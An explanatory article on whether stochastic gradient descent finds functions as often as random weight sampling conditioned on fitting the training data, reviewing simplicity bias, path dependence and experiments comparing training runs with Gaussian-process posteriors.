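# Does gradient descent act like random sampling of network weights, conditioned on fitting the training data?

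## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

The Bayesian sampling hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why neural networks give good answers on data outside their training set. Suppose you drew all of a network's internal numbers at random, many times, and kept only the draws that fit the training data. According to the hypothesis, training reaches each possible solution about as often as this procedure would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) gave the main statement of the hypothesis in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, and their answer was "well, almost". If they are right, what a network learns depends mostly on its architecture (how its units connect) and its data, and rather little on the route that training takes.

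### Weights, training and the puzzle

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For example, a network can take the 784 pixel values of a handwritten digit's image and classify the digit as even or odd. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, replaces a negative sum with zero and passes the result to the next layer. The sign of the final sum determines the answer. Mingard and colleagues trained one such network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and about 1.85 million weights, on 10,000 images.

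Training starts from random weights. They come from an initialization distribution, usually a Gaussian or uniform distribution centered on zero. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct labels, for instance the average squared difference. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of training examples, works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights a little in that direction:

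θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss on the batch and η is the step size. After many such steps, a large network usually makes no errors on its training set. (People also use the name SGD loosely for variants such as Adam, which rescale the steps.) Generalization is how well the trained network does on a test set, made up of examples not used in training.

Zero training error does little to determine how a network labels the test set. Suppose the test set holds 100 images of digits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label them even or odd, about 10³⁰, and a network this large should be able to produce any of them while still getting every training image right. More than half of those labelings contain between 47 and 53 mistakes, as expected from coin flipping. Mingard and colleagues calculated that only about 10⁻²³ percent contain three or fewer, yet trained networks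 routinely produce one of these. The networks aren't limited to accurate labelings, since Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that networks of this kind can also memorize images with random labels, using moderately more computation.

Much of the literature attributes neural networks' ability to generalize to gradient descent itself, which in some settings provably favors certain solutions, such as those that separate two classes by the widest margin. The Bayesian sampling hypothesis instead attributes it to properties the network has before training.

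The hypothesis is about picking at random among *weights*, not among *functions*. Enormous numbers of weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. Picking at random among functions, with equal chances, would be useless when there are 10³⁰ labelings to choose from. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) simulated a learner that does this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* Their task had 128 possible inputs. The learner saw the labels of 64 and then picked, with equal chances, any labeling of the whole set that agreed with those 64. It did no better than guessing on the other 64 inputs.

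### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, named the parameter-function map M, which takes a setting of the weights θ to the function f that the network computes with those weights, so M(θ) = f. In this literature, a "function" usually means the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed, finite set of inputs, typically the training images plus some test images. Two networks that give the same labels to all of these inputs count as the same function, even if they would label some other image differently. Counting would be infeasible without this coarse definition, but a count gives no information about inputs outside the list.

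Now draw θ from the initialization distribution p(θ). The function prior is the probability that the resulting untrained network computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

The factor 1[…] is 1 where the weights give f and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the share of weight space that gives f, weighted by p. Many authors call this share the volume of f.

Next comes a training set S. Strike out every function that gets a training label wrong, and rescale the remainder so that it sums to one. The result is the posterior:

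P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule (hence the B) with a likelihood of 1 for functions that fit and 0 for the rest. The data only rule out functions that don't fit, so the ratio of posterior probabilities between any two functions that do fit is the same as the ratio of their priors.

Guess and Check is a simple way, in principle, to draw from the posterior. It draws a full set of random weights, tests it on the training data, and starts over with a new set until one fits. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that one completed run is statistically equivalent to a single exact draw from the posterior. A run takes 1/P(S) draws of the weights on average, and this number grows quickly with the size of the training set,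 so nobody trains useful networks this way.

The optimizer distribution covers what people do instead:

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ₁) = f] T(θ₁|θ₀, S) p(θ₀) dθ₀ dθ₁

T(θ₁|θ₀, S) is the probability that training on S from the starting weights θ₀ stops at θ₁. It is a probability because SGD picks its batches at random. The probability that SGD finds a given function is then how often that function results when a network is trained from random weights until it fits S. Mingard and colleagues normally stopped training after the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors, and they discarded runs that never reached zero errors.

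The Bayesian sampling hypothesis is then one line long:

P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S)

An earlier version of the hypothesis was about weights. To apply a theorem that bounds the test error of Bayesian learners, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed informally in 2018 that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". The version about functions is weaker, because SGD may reach only a small part of the region of weights that produce f, as long as it lands in that region as often as random sampling would.

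P_B(f|S) measures the size of the region where the weights compute f, while P_SGD(f|S) measures the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training ends at f. These are different sets, and Mingard and colleagues say they would not expect the two distributions to match for an arbitrary learner. For neural networks, they argue heuristically that if the regions differ in volume by many orders of magnitude, the basins probably differ in the same direction, because training is unlikely to miss a very large region. The argument is weaker when the differences are smaller. If two functions have volumes within a factor of three of each other, the local shape of the loss could easily determine which has the larger basin.

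### A worked example

Suppose exactly three functions, A, B and C, fit the training data, and their prior masses are 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷. The total P(S) is 0.0101001, so Guess and Check would need about 99 draws on average to find one that fits. Dividing each function's mass by P(S) gives its posterior probability. Multiplying that by 100,000 gives the expected number of training runs, out of 100,000, that end at that function if the hypothesis is exactly true. The last two columns show invented outcomes.

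| Function | Prior mass | Posterior probability | Expected runs | Outcome that fits | Outcome that refutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻² | 0.990 | 99,009 | 97,000 | 40,000 |
| B | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0099 | 990 | 2,998 | 25,000 |
| C | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00001 | 1 | 2 | 35,000 |

In the outcome that fits, B turns up three times as often as the hypothesis predicts. Mingard and colleagues would still count this as a match, because they claim agreement "to first order", on a logarithmic scale. Their main experiment compared a million training runs with an approximation to the posterior, and the two probabilities of a function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. In the refuting outcome, C turns up about 35,000 times as often as predicted. A third of the training runs produce C, but random weights that fit the data almost never do, so the preference for C must come from training.

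Rare functions are mostly too improbable to test this way. Under the hypothesis, C would appear an average of 0.1 times in 10,000 runs, so we would learn nothing from its absence. Mingard and colleagues used between 10,000 and a million runs per experiment, and they conjecture that the match extends to the improbable functions that make many test errors.

They also concede that batch size, step size and the choice of optimizer have measurable second-order effects on the frequencies. These effects matter for getting the last percent of accuracy out of a network, but the hypothesis is meant to explain why a network with far more weights than data points generalizes at all.

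### Three claims that need separate evidence

Two other claims travel with the Bayesian sampling hypothesis, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

The volume hypothesis is the claim that, among weights that fit the data, those that generalize well fill most of the volume. If so, Guess and Check should usually return a good network, and the natural test is to compare its test accuracy with that of SGD. Not all papers use the term this way. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) also defines it by low test error among weights with zero training error, but notes that others mean the volume of regions with low *training* error. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) defines it as the claim that gradient descent and randomly chosen parameters have similar chances of arriving at a given test loss. This is close to the Bayesian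 sampling hypothesis, but with all functions of equal test loss grouped together.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of random weights to produce functions with short descriptions. It is a property of P(f) alone and doesn't depend on a training set or an optimizer. Experiments since 2018 have found it in small networks by counting the functions that random weights produce. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, and so has a simplicity bias of some sort. On that view, presenting a network's prior as a stand-in for one universal preference for simplicity adds little, and it is more informative to say which functions a given architecture favors.

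If P_SGD and P_B matched exactly, the volume hypothesis would also hold wherever SGD generalizes well, because equal distributions have equal average error. The converse is false. Suppose two functions fit the training data and each makes exactly one mistake on 100 test images, one on image 17 and the other on image 42. Random fitting weights give the first function 99 percent of the time and the second 1 percent of the time, while SGD does the reverse. Guess and Check and SGD then both have 99 percent test accuracy, so the volume hypothesis holds, but the Bayesian sampling hypothesis fails because P_B and P_SGD differ by a factor of 99 on each function.

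Mingard and colleagues found a milder case of this in practice when they compared two mathematical idealizations on the digit task. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) is the distribution over functions of an infinitely wide network with random weights, and after conditioning on the data it serves as a proxy for the posterior. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitesimally small steps. They drew ten million functions from each. The average test errors were nearly the same, 1.61 percent for the NNGP and 1.69 percent for the NTK. But the NTK draws were heavily concentrated on a single function with two errors, and functions that carried 22.5 percent of the NNGP's probability never appeared among them. The NTK is not SGD as people run it, so this does not count directly against the hypothesis, but it shows that two methods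 can have similar average test errors and still produce functions with very different probabilities.

The difference can matter a good deal once the inputs change. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses an example that he credits to Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to tell blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. It can use either color or form, and both rules are perfect on the training data and on any test data of the same kind. The rules give different answers only when someone swaps the colors. Hubinger says that trained networks always use color. If networks with randomly sampled weights that fit the training data used form instead, ordinary test accuracy would not show the difference.

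Proofs about random fitting weights therefore support the volume hypothesis but don't establish how often SGD finds each function. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) is a recent example, and its proof involves no optimizer. It considers a network of width W and depth D whose weights are chosen uniformly at random from all bounded settings that fit n noiseless training examples. If some smaller network, of width w and depth d, already explains the data, then with high probability the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most of the order of wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. This is because the small network can be embedded in the large one in exponentially many ways. When each weight is allowed to vary slightly, these copies fill a much larger volume than the fitting weights that generalize badly.

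Simplicity bias produces good generalization only if the true function is simple in the sense the bias favors. On random labels, it is useless or worse. Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias and a poor explanation on its own, because whether a solution "generalizes well" depends on the test data as well as the network and its training set. That seems right, but it leaves open whether SGD draws from the same distribution as random sampling conditioned on fitting the training data.

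### Path dependence

In AI safety, the question of whether the route matters is called path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define it as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details and dynamics of its training. They treat it as a cluster of properties that they suspect, but have not proved, go together. These include whether runs with different random seeds end up different, whether small changes to the set-up or interventions early in training alter the final model, whether structures that form early survive to the end, and whether one can predict the finished model by inspecting it halfway through training.

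They also ask a question directly relevant to the Bayesian sampling hypothesis, which is whether the inductive bias (whatever leads training to one fitting solution rather than another) has a closed form, meaning a rule that ranks two candidate solutions from the solutions alone. The alternative they describe is a rule for what the network learns in the first tenth of training, then a rule for the next tenth that depends on what it has already learned, and so on to the end.

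If gradient descent matched random sampling, the probability that training produces a given function would have a closed form. In the worked example, P(A)/P(B) is 100, so training would be 100 times as likely to produce A as B. The calculation does not use the order of the batches or the state of the network after its first pass through the data. P(f) is hard to estimate for a real network, but it depends only on the untrained network. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger took the work of Mingard and colleagues as evidence that the specifics of how gradient descent reaches a solution mostly do not matter. He described them as comparing final sets of weights, but they compared functions on small test sets, and agreement there is a weaker result.

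In the same talk, he cited differences between runs as evidence for high path dependence. For example, fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT had seen the same data but generalized differently. Such differences do not by themselves conflict with a match, because the posterior can be spread over many functions. If three functions have posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and SGD matches them exactly, two independent runs will learn different functions 62 percent of the time. Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 initializations on their 128-input task and got many different functions, which they found unsurprising because 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data.

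The outcome of a single run can depend on its starting weights even if the frequencies of outcomes across many runs match the posterior, P_B(f|S). For example, gradient descent on the full training set, without random batches, is deterministic, so the starting weights determine the outcome. Someone who inspected a run at its start or midpoint might therefore predict its outcome far better than they could from P_B(f|S) alone.

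A change in the frequencies themselves would count against a match. P_B(f|S) depends on which examples S contains, not on their order. Suppose that training on the examples in one order produces the three functions in 50, 30 and 20 percent of runs, and training on them in another order produces them in 10, 10 and 80 percent. At least one of these sets of frequencies must differ from the posterior. Yet both can be within a factor of ten of it, so a match "to first order" can still allow quite a lot of path dependence.

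## Random networks on Boolean functions

The Bayesian sampling hypothesis starts from the function prior P(f), which can be estimated without training if the network is small enough that random weights often give the same function twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues built such a network in 2018. It has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs (units that replace a negative sum with zero), and one binary output, with about 2,000 weights in all.

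Seven binary inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a list of 128 zeros and ones, called a Boolean function, completely describes the network's behavior. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the researchers checked that the network can produce almost all of them.

### How often each function turns up

They drew random weights ten billion times from one distribution and ten million times from each of several others, and counted the functions. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no function twice. In fact the same functions kept coming back. Ranked from most to least common, their frequencies closely followed a Zipf law:

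P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸)

Here r is the function's rank. The logarithm is about 89, so the most common function has a probability of about 1/89, the second most common has half that probability, and the thousandth has a thousandth of it. The formula has no free parameters. Sampling the weights from Gaussian or uniform distributions of various widths gave nearly the same curve.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude, a figure they extrapolated from the Zipf law. With ten billion draws, one can't measure probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰, so the counts cover about eight orders of magnitude. If the law holds over the whole range, functions with an expected count below one in ten billion draws account for nearly four-fifths of the total probability.

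### Complexity and the coding-theorem bound

The common functions were simple. The usual formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a string. A very short program can print 128 zeros, but for most strings of 128 coin flips, no program is much shorter than one that quotes the string in full.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a stand-in based on Lempel-Ziv (LZ) compression. The algorithm reads through the string and adds a word to a dictionary each time it meets a new pattern. For a string of n bits, the complexity is

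K(f) = log₂(n) × (words reading forward + words reading backward) / 2

except that a constant string scores log₂(n). With 128 bits, log₂(n) is 7, so a constant function scores 7 and a function that needs 12 words in each direction scores 84. The measure makes mistakes. It rates the digits of π as complex, for instance, although a short program prints them. But the researchers found similar patterns when they used the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, or how often flipping an input changes the output.

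In a sample of a hundred million draws, every function with a high probability had a low LZ complexity. The probabilities also stayed under a ceiling that falls exponentially as complexity rises:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure, but not on f. Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis derived this bound for input-output maps in general, following Leonid Levin's 1974 coding theorem about random computer programs.

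Such bounds hold because, when the map from weights to functions is easy to describe, every probable function has a short description. Anyone who has the map's description can compute each function's probability and build a code in which a function of probability p gets a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits. The map's description plus the codeword then describes the function, so a function without a short description can't be probable. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function that takes 120 bits to describe has a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶.

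This upper bound allows a bias toward simple functions but doesn't require one. If all functions were equally likely, each would have probability 2⁻¹²⁸. No list of 128 bits takes much more than 128 bits to describe, so every function would still satisfy the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the argument does not prove a map is biased, only that any bias will take this form. They rely on the counts for evidence that the bias exists in their network.

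Individual simple functions can also be rare. In an appendix to their 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues describe a function of five binary inputs that outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal. Its list of outputs is very regular, with 1001 repeated eight times, yet it never appeared in a hundred million random draws. They argue that such functions come from unusually simple settings of the weights, and that these settings are so scarce that such functions have little probability even when combined.

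The same preprint recounts an earlier proof of bias for one very small architecture, a perceptron (a network with no hidden layers) without a constant term. With random weights, every possible number of 1s in its output list is equally likely. Far fewer lists are almost entirely 0s than are half 0s and half 1s, so each lopsided list is far more probable than a typical balanced one.

### The first comparison with training

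Valle Pérez and colleagues then asked whether training finds functions at the rates the prior predicts. They fixed a target function with LZ complexity 84, trained the network on 118 of the 128 inputs, and recorded which function it learned. They repeated this for many training sets and averaged each function's frequency. Plain SGD never reached zero training error on this task, so they used Adam and a variant of SGD they named advSGD, which gives more weight to examples the network has recently got wrong. They estimated the posterior with an NNGP.

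The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. They called this "promising evidence" and said that the question needed much more work.

However, part of the agreement comes from the design of the test. A function that differs from the target on one input can fit a training set only if that input is among the ten left out, which happens for 7.8 percent of training sets. For a function that differs on two inputs, the figure is 0.55 percent. Averaged over training sets, even an unbiased learner that picked uniformly among the 1,024 functions that fit each training set would find each one-mistake function 14 times as often as each two-mistake function. Any two methods that always fit the data will therefore show some correlation on this test.

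The result also depended on the standard deviation assumed for the weights in the NNGP. The match was close at 10, in the paper's units, but the correlation was much worse at 1. Under the hypothesis, this value can't be chosen freely, because the prior should come from the distribution that training starts from.

Another appendix to the 2018 paper describes signs that SGD and random sampling diverge. The researchers measured the variance of the weights in trained networks and found it about ten times smaller than the variances in their calculations. They then put the measured variance into their theoretical guarantee on test error, which assumes random sampling. The resulting guarantee allowed more than 50 percent error on a two-way choice, which made it useless.

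They suggest that SGD may favor better solutions than the prior alone would. This could happen if SGD finds flat regions, where the loss stays low as the weights change, more often than expected from their volume. But they note that the variance of trained weights need not equal the variance of the prior that best describes SGD. The evidence is indirect because the experiment didn't show any particular function turning up too often or too rarely.

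### Weakening the bias on purpose

ReLU networks have a strong bias toward simple functions and generalize well, but the 2018 results left open whether the bias causes the generalization. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing whether generalization changes with it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to do this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), the published version of the 2023 preprint.

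They replaced the ReLUs with tanh units, which squash each sum into the range from −1 to 1, and built a network with ten hidden layers of 40 units for the same seven-input problem. The width σ_w of the initial weight distribution strongly affects how a deep tanh network behaves. When σ_w is small, the signals from two different inputs grow more alike from layer to layer. When σ_w is above a threshold, the signals from similar inputs grow less alike, which physicists call the chaotic regime. In the limit of infinitely many layers and infinitely large σ_w, the outputs for different inputs are unrelated, and Mingard and colleagues show in an appendix that all labelings are then equally likely. The coding-theorem bound holds in this case, but there is no simplicity bias.

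The experiments used values of σ_w from 1 to 8. At 1, the function prior looks much like that of a ReLU network. At 8, the bias toward simple functions is weaker, but Mingard and colleagues still estimate that the simplest functions are 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Because the average probability is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, each of the simplest functions still has a probability of only around 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

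The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and the bias toward simple functions may or may not offset this growth. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), the probability of drawing a function of complexity K is proportional to 2^K × 2^(−αK), or 2^((1−α)K). If α is 1, the two effects cancel and all complexities are equally likely. If α is 0.9, a random draw is about a thousand times as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 20. The measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and leaned heavily toward complex functions at σ_w = 8.

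The researchers trained both networks with advSGD on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 8 made far more mistakes than the one with σ_w = 1. It usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the network with σ_w = 1 usually learned simpler ones. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

This is better evidence for the Bayesian sampling hypothesis than it may look. Even at σ_w = 8, the most probable individual functions are simple. If training selected the most probable function that fits the data, it should still have produced simple functions at σ_w = 8. Instead it produced complex ones, as a random draw would, because there are so many of them.

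Mingard and colleagues also predicted the outcome of training from the prior. They averaged over training sets of size m and used

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) comes from untrained networks. The second factor is the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples. With an error rate of 10 percent and 64 examples, this chance is about 1 in 850. The estimate of ε(K) uses the five most accurate functions found at each complexity. This is a crude shortcut, but the predictions followed the main trends in the trained networks for both values of σ_w, several targets and several training set sizes.

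They saw the same pattern on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Test error rose as they increased σ_w or added layers to a tanh network. When they corrupted some of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, the more strongly biased network's advantage shrank. They could not calculate the posterior for networks of this size, so here they argue from the similarity to the Boolean case.

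One weakness in the design is that σ_w sets both the prior and the starting point of gradient descent. A network that starts with large weights may train differently, which might explain some of the extra errors. The successful predictions from P(K) count against this explanation but don't rule it out.

### Architectures whose random functions are not simple

Tanh networks with large weights are not the only exception. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) surveyed random networks of many designs and concluded that simplicity bias depends on a network's components and is not inherent to neural networks.

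For most of the survey they used networks with two continuous inputs and one continuous output. They evaluated each random network on a 64 by 64 grid of points to produce a grayscale image, then measured the image's complexity. Their main measure splits the image into waves and averages their frequencies, weighted by each wave's strength. Noisier images score higher. LZ compression and a similar measure based on polynomials gave closely correlated results.

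Random ReLU networks almost always gave smooth pictures, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, the pictures rapidly became more complex as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lower the complexity or keep it steady, as does layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, raises the complexity. The number of units per layer made no difference.

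Teney and colleagues also designed a network with no preference among frequencies. It has a single layer of sine units with fixed input weights, one for each frequency, and its random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they report that it is useless in practice because it doesn't generalize. This suggests that gradient descent isn't enough by itself to produce simple solutions.

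A preference for simple functions can also prevent a network from generalizing. Teney and colleagues trained networks to label lists of integers according to the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number. The smaller this number, the more often the correct label flips as the sum grows. Of three versions of the task, ReLU networks learned only the one whose labels flip least often. On the other two, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other types of unit learned all three versions when the researchers multiplied the input to each unit by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for the versions whose labels flip more often. Some types of unit didn't work even with tuning, so matching a network's preferred complexity to that of the target isn't enough to ensure generalization.

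In another experiment, the training images showed a digit next to a colored band, and either one could predict the label. Networks with a strong bias toward simplicity relied on the color, while networks with a somewhat weaker bias made better use of the digit.

The same components matter in language models. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using new random weights each time. The sequences were more repetitive than random tokens would be. Replacing the model's standard units with ReLUs made the sequences even simpler, while tanh or sine units made them more complex.

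They also started gradient descent from weights that gave a complex function, in an architecture that favors simple ones, and training did not end at a complex function. The starting point may therefore matter less than the architecture, which eases the worry about σ_w, although they used different networks from Mingard and colleagues.

### What a biased prior leaves unproved about SGD

The formal claim in *Neural Redshift* is much weaker than the Bayesian sampling hypothesis. Teney and colleagues propose that if one architecture has more complex random functions than another, its trained functions will be more complex too, but they don't say by how much. The claim would still hold if gradient descent made every architecture's trained functions much simpler. They also say their results don't contradict earlier work on the biases of gradient descent, which can reach complex functions even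 where most of the weight space gives simple ones.

The prediction from P(K) is closer to the hypothesis, but it groups together all functions of the same complexity. A match in complexity, like a match in test accuracy, can therefore hide large differences between individual functions. Settling this requires counting how often training ends at each function, which Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues did on image data in 2020.

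The prior also covers only what is present before training. Mingard and colleagues write that SGD may add useful biases of its own, particularly through feature learning, in which the hidden layers adapt to the data. For large models such as GPT-4, they think much of the recent progress probably comes from biases the optimizer introduces. The 2023 preprint had credited that progress to biases "well beyond just simplicity", without naming the optimizer as their source.

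## A million training runs compared with a Gaussian process

To count how often training ends at each function, researchers have to train the same network on the same data many times, changing only the starting weights and the random batches. Mingard and colleagues did this a million times in the main experiment of their 2020 paper and compared the counts with a million samples from an approximate posterior. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version of the paper in February 2021.

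### The main experiment

Every run trained the network described earlier, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, to classify MNIST digits as odd or even. All runs used the same 10,000 training images and 100 test images. The loss was the average squared difference between the network's output and a target of +1 for odd digits and −1 for even ones. SGD used batches of 32 images and a step size of 0.01. When a run reached zero training errors, the researchers stopped it and recorded its function, meaning the 100 labels it gave to the test images.

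The researchers could not sample the posterior with Guess and Check, because random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images. They instead used the NNGP, which treats the outputs for any set of images as jointly Gaussian. Given the training outputs, a standard formula gives the distribution of the test outputs, so there is no need to train a network or search for weights. The researchers drew a million sets of test outputs from this distribution and kept only the sign of each output.

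The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the Gaussian process draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability for each method. The average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so both methods concentrate on the same tiny fraction of the functions that fit. On the 100 test images, SGD made an average of 1.88 mistakes and the Gaussian process made 1.61.

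The match is close but not exact. About 23,000 training runs ended at functions outside the shared set, compared with about 400 Gaussian process draws. Two samples of equal size from the same distribution should have roughly equal numbers outside the shared set. SGD therefore has a small probability of reaching functions that the Gaussian process almost never produces.

Functions with many mistakes are too rare to appear in either sample. To estimate their posterior probabilities, the researchers randomly flipped some of the correct test labels and calculated the probability of the resulting labels, repeating this 20 times for each number of mistakes. The probability fell roughly exponentially as the number of mistakes increased, and it can vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude across functions that fit the training data. The estimates are rough, and when the researchers used them to estimate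 the total probability of all functions, they got about 0.1 instead of 1. They considered this encouraging given how widely the probabilities vary.

### Other networks, data and optimizers

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), film reviews and a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. The networks included convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what came before. Besides plain SGD, they tried the variants Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop. The probabilities were correlated in every case, but the amount of scatter varied.

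On clothing images, changing the architecture moved both distributions in the same direction. The researchers added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of the image, to a convolutional network. The most probable function with one mistake then became more probable both under Adam and in the posterior. In a run of this network with squared-error loss, SGD and the Gaussian process both returned one particular function more than 99 percent of the time. This agreement is very close but concerns only that function.

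The researchers reported how much probability the shared functions carry for several comparisons with squared-error loss:

| Task | Test items | Optimizer | Posterior on shared functions | Optimizer's probability on shared functions | Mean error, optimizer | Mean error, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | SGD | 99.96% | 97.70% | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Film reviews | 50 | Adadelta | 54.1% | 77.0% | 5.22% | 5.04% |
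| Ionosphere | 50 | Adam | 43.1% | 99.8% | 4.59% | 5.41% |
| Digits, 20% of training labels randomized | 50 | SGD | 99.3% | 24.3% | 13.4% | 5.80% |

The middle rows are hard to interpret. For the film reviews, the researchers had only 2,200 training runs to compare with 26,000 Gaussian process draws, and a small sample misses many functions even if the underlying distributions are identical. They describe these results as evidence that the probabilities have the same order of magnitude, and the samples are too small to support much more than that.

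The size of the training set had a clearer effect. With Adam on the digits, mean test error fell from 6.65 percent with 1,000 training images to 3.33 percent with 5,000, 2.20 percent with 10,000 and 0.89 percent with 20,000. The match with the posterior also became closer as the training set grew. More data rule out more functions, so the probability concentrates on fewer of them. In a similar comparison using Adagrad with only 1,000 images, the functions found by the Gaussian process accounted for about 40 percent of the optimizer's probability. Later experiments tested the effect of training-set size without the Gaussian approximation by drawing random weights directly.

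### The stand-in for the posterior

None of these comparisons on real data uses the exact posterior of the trained network. The Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network and conditions on a slightly different event. P_B(f|S) as defined requires only that every training output has the correct sign. The calculation required each output to lie close to its target of +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. An SGD run could stop with an output of 0.1 on an odd digit, since the sign was already right. Mingard and colleagues chose the narrow tolerance to imitate training that reaches a small loss, and concede that the procedure is not fully Bayesian.

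The approximation is cruder for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which they used in many of their experiments because networks train faster with it. The posterior then has no exact formula, so they used expectation propagation, which replaces it with a Gaussian and tends to give probabilities that are too small. To correct this, they multiplied the probabilities by a constant so that the total over the functions found by the optimizer was one. The constant was 3.59 for the digits, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews.

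After such a correction, the comparison can only test relative probabilities. The correction also assumes that the optimizer has found nearly all the functions that matter. Direct sampling supports this assumption for the digits. The assumption is doubtful for the other two tasks, because the shared functions held only about half of the posterior when the researchers could sample it.

They checked the approximations on the small network with seven binary inputs, where Guess and Check is feasible. They fixed a target function, drew random weights ten billion times and kept the draws that matched it on 32 training inputs out of 128. For all seven targets they tried, the SGD and posterior probabilities had similar orders of magnitude. With cross-entropy loss, SGD consistently gave the most likely functions about twice the probability that the posterior did. That difference is small on a logarithmic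 scale, but when one function dominates, doubling its probability can noticeably change the average accuracy.

The Gaussian process with squared-error loss also did reasonably well on this check, but expectation propagation greatly underestimated the probabilities for the more complex targets. For the most complex ones, its samples never contained the same function twice. Some of the scatter in the cross-entropy experiments may therefore come from errors in the posterior estimate, as Mingard and colleagues suggest.

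This check is the paper's best evidence that the match isn't an artifact of infinite width. But the researchers had to pick targets that random weights produce fairly often, since otherwise no draw would have fit the data. The check therefore covers only targets that the prior already favors, where a match is most likely.

### Where the optimizer makes a difference

The posterior doesn't depend on the batch size, so if changing only the batch size changes the results, the difference must come from training. On the digits with Adam and cross-entropy loss, the mean test error was 1.13 percent with batches of 32, 2.20 percent with batches of 128 and 2.67 percent with batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size for batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14 percent, and the probabilities of the most common functions then closely resembled those for batches of 128.

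With squared-error loss the trend reversed, and larger batches gave better results. Small batches therefore do not always help generalization.

The choice of optimizer mattered about as much. With batches of 128, the mean error was 2.63 percent for Adagrad, 2.20 for Adam, 1.23 for Adadelta and 1.02 for RMSprop. Adam and Adagrad found the same functions with very similar frequencies, and so did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. The researchers compared the optimizers directly, so this result doesn't involve the Gaussian process. At most one of the pairs can match the posterior exactly.

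These differences would matter to an engineer, since going from 2.63 to 1.02 mistakes per 100 images removes more than half of the errors. But they are small compared with the roughly 50 mistakes that guessing between odd and even would produce. The hypothesis is meant to explain why all four optimizers avoid nearly all of those mistakes.

They also continued some runs for 64 passes through the data after the training error had reached zero. With cross-entropy loss, this lowered Adam's test error from 2.20 to 1.73 percent and reduced the scatter around the posterior. They suggest that extra training lets the optimizer move closer to its long-run average behavior. If so, the optimizer's path affects the result somewhat more in runs that stop early.

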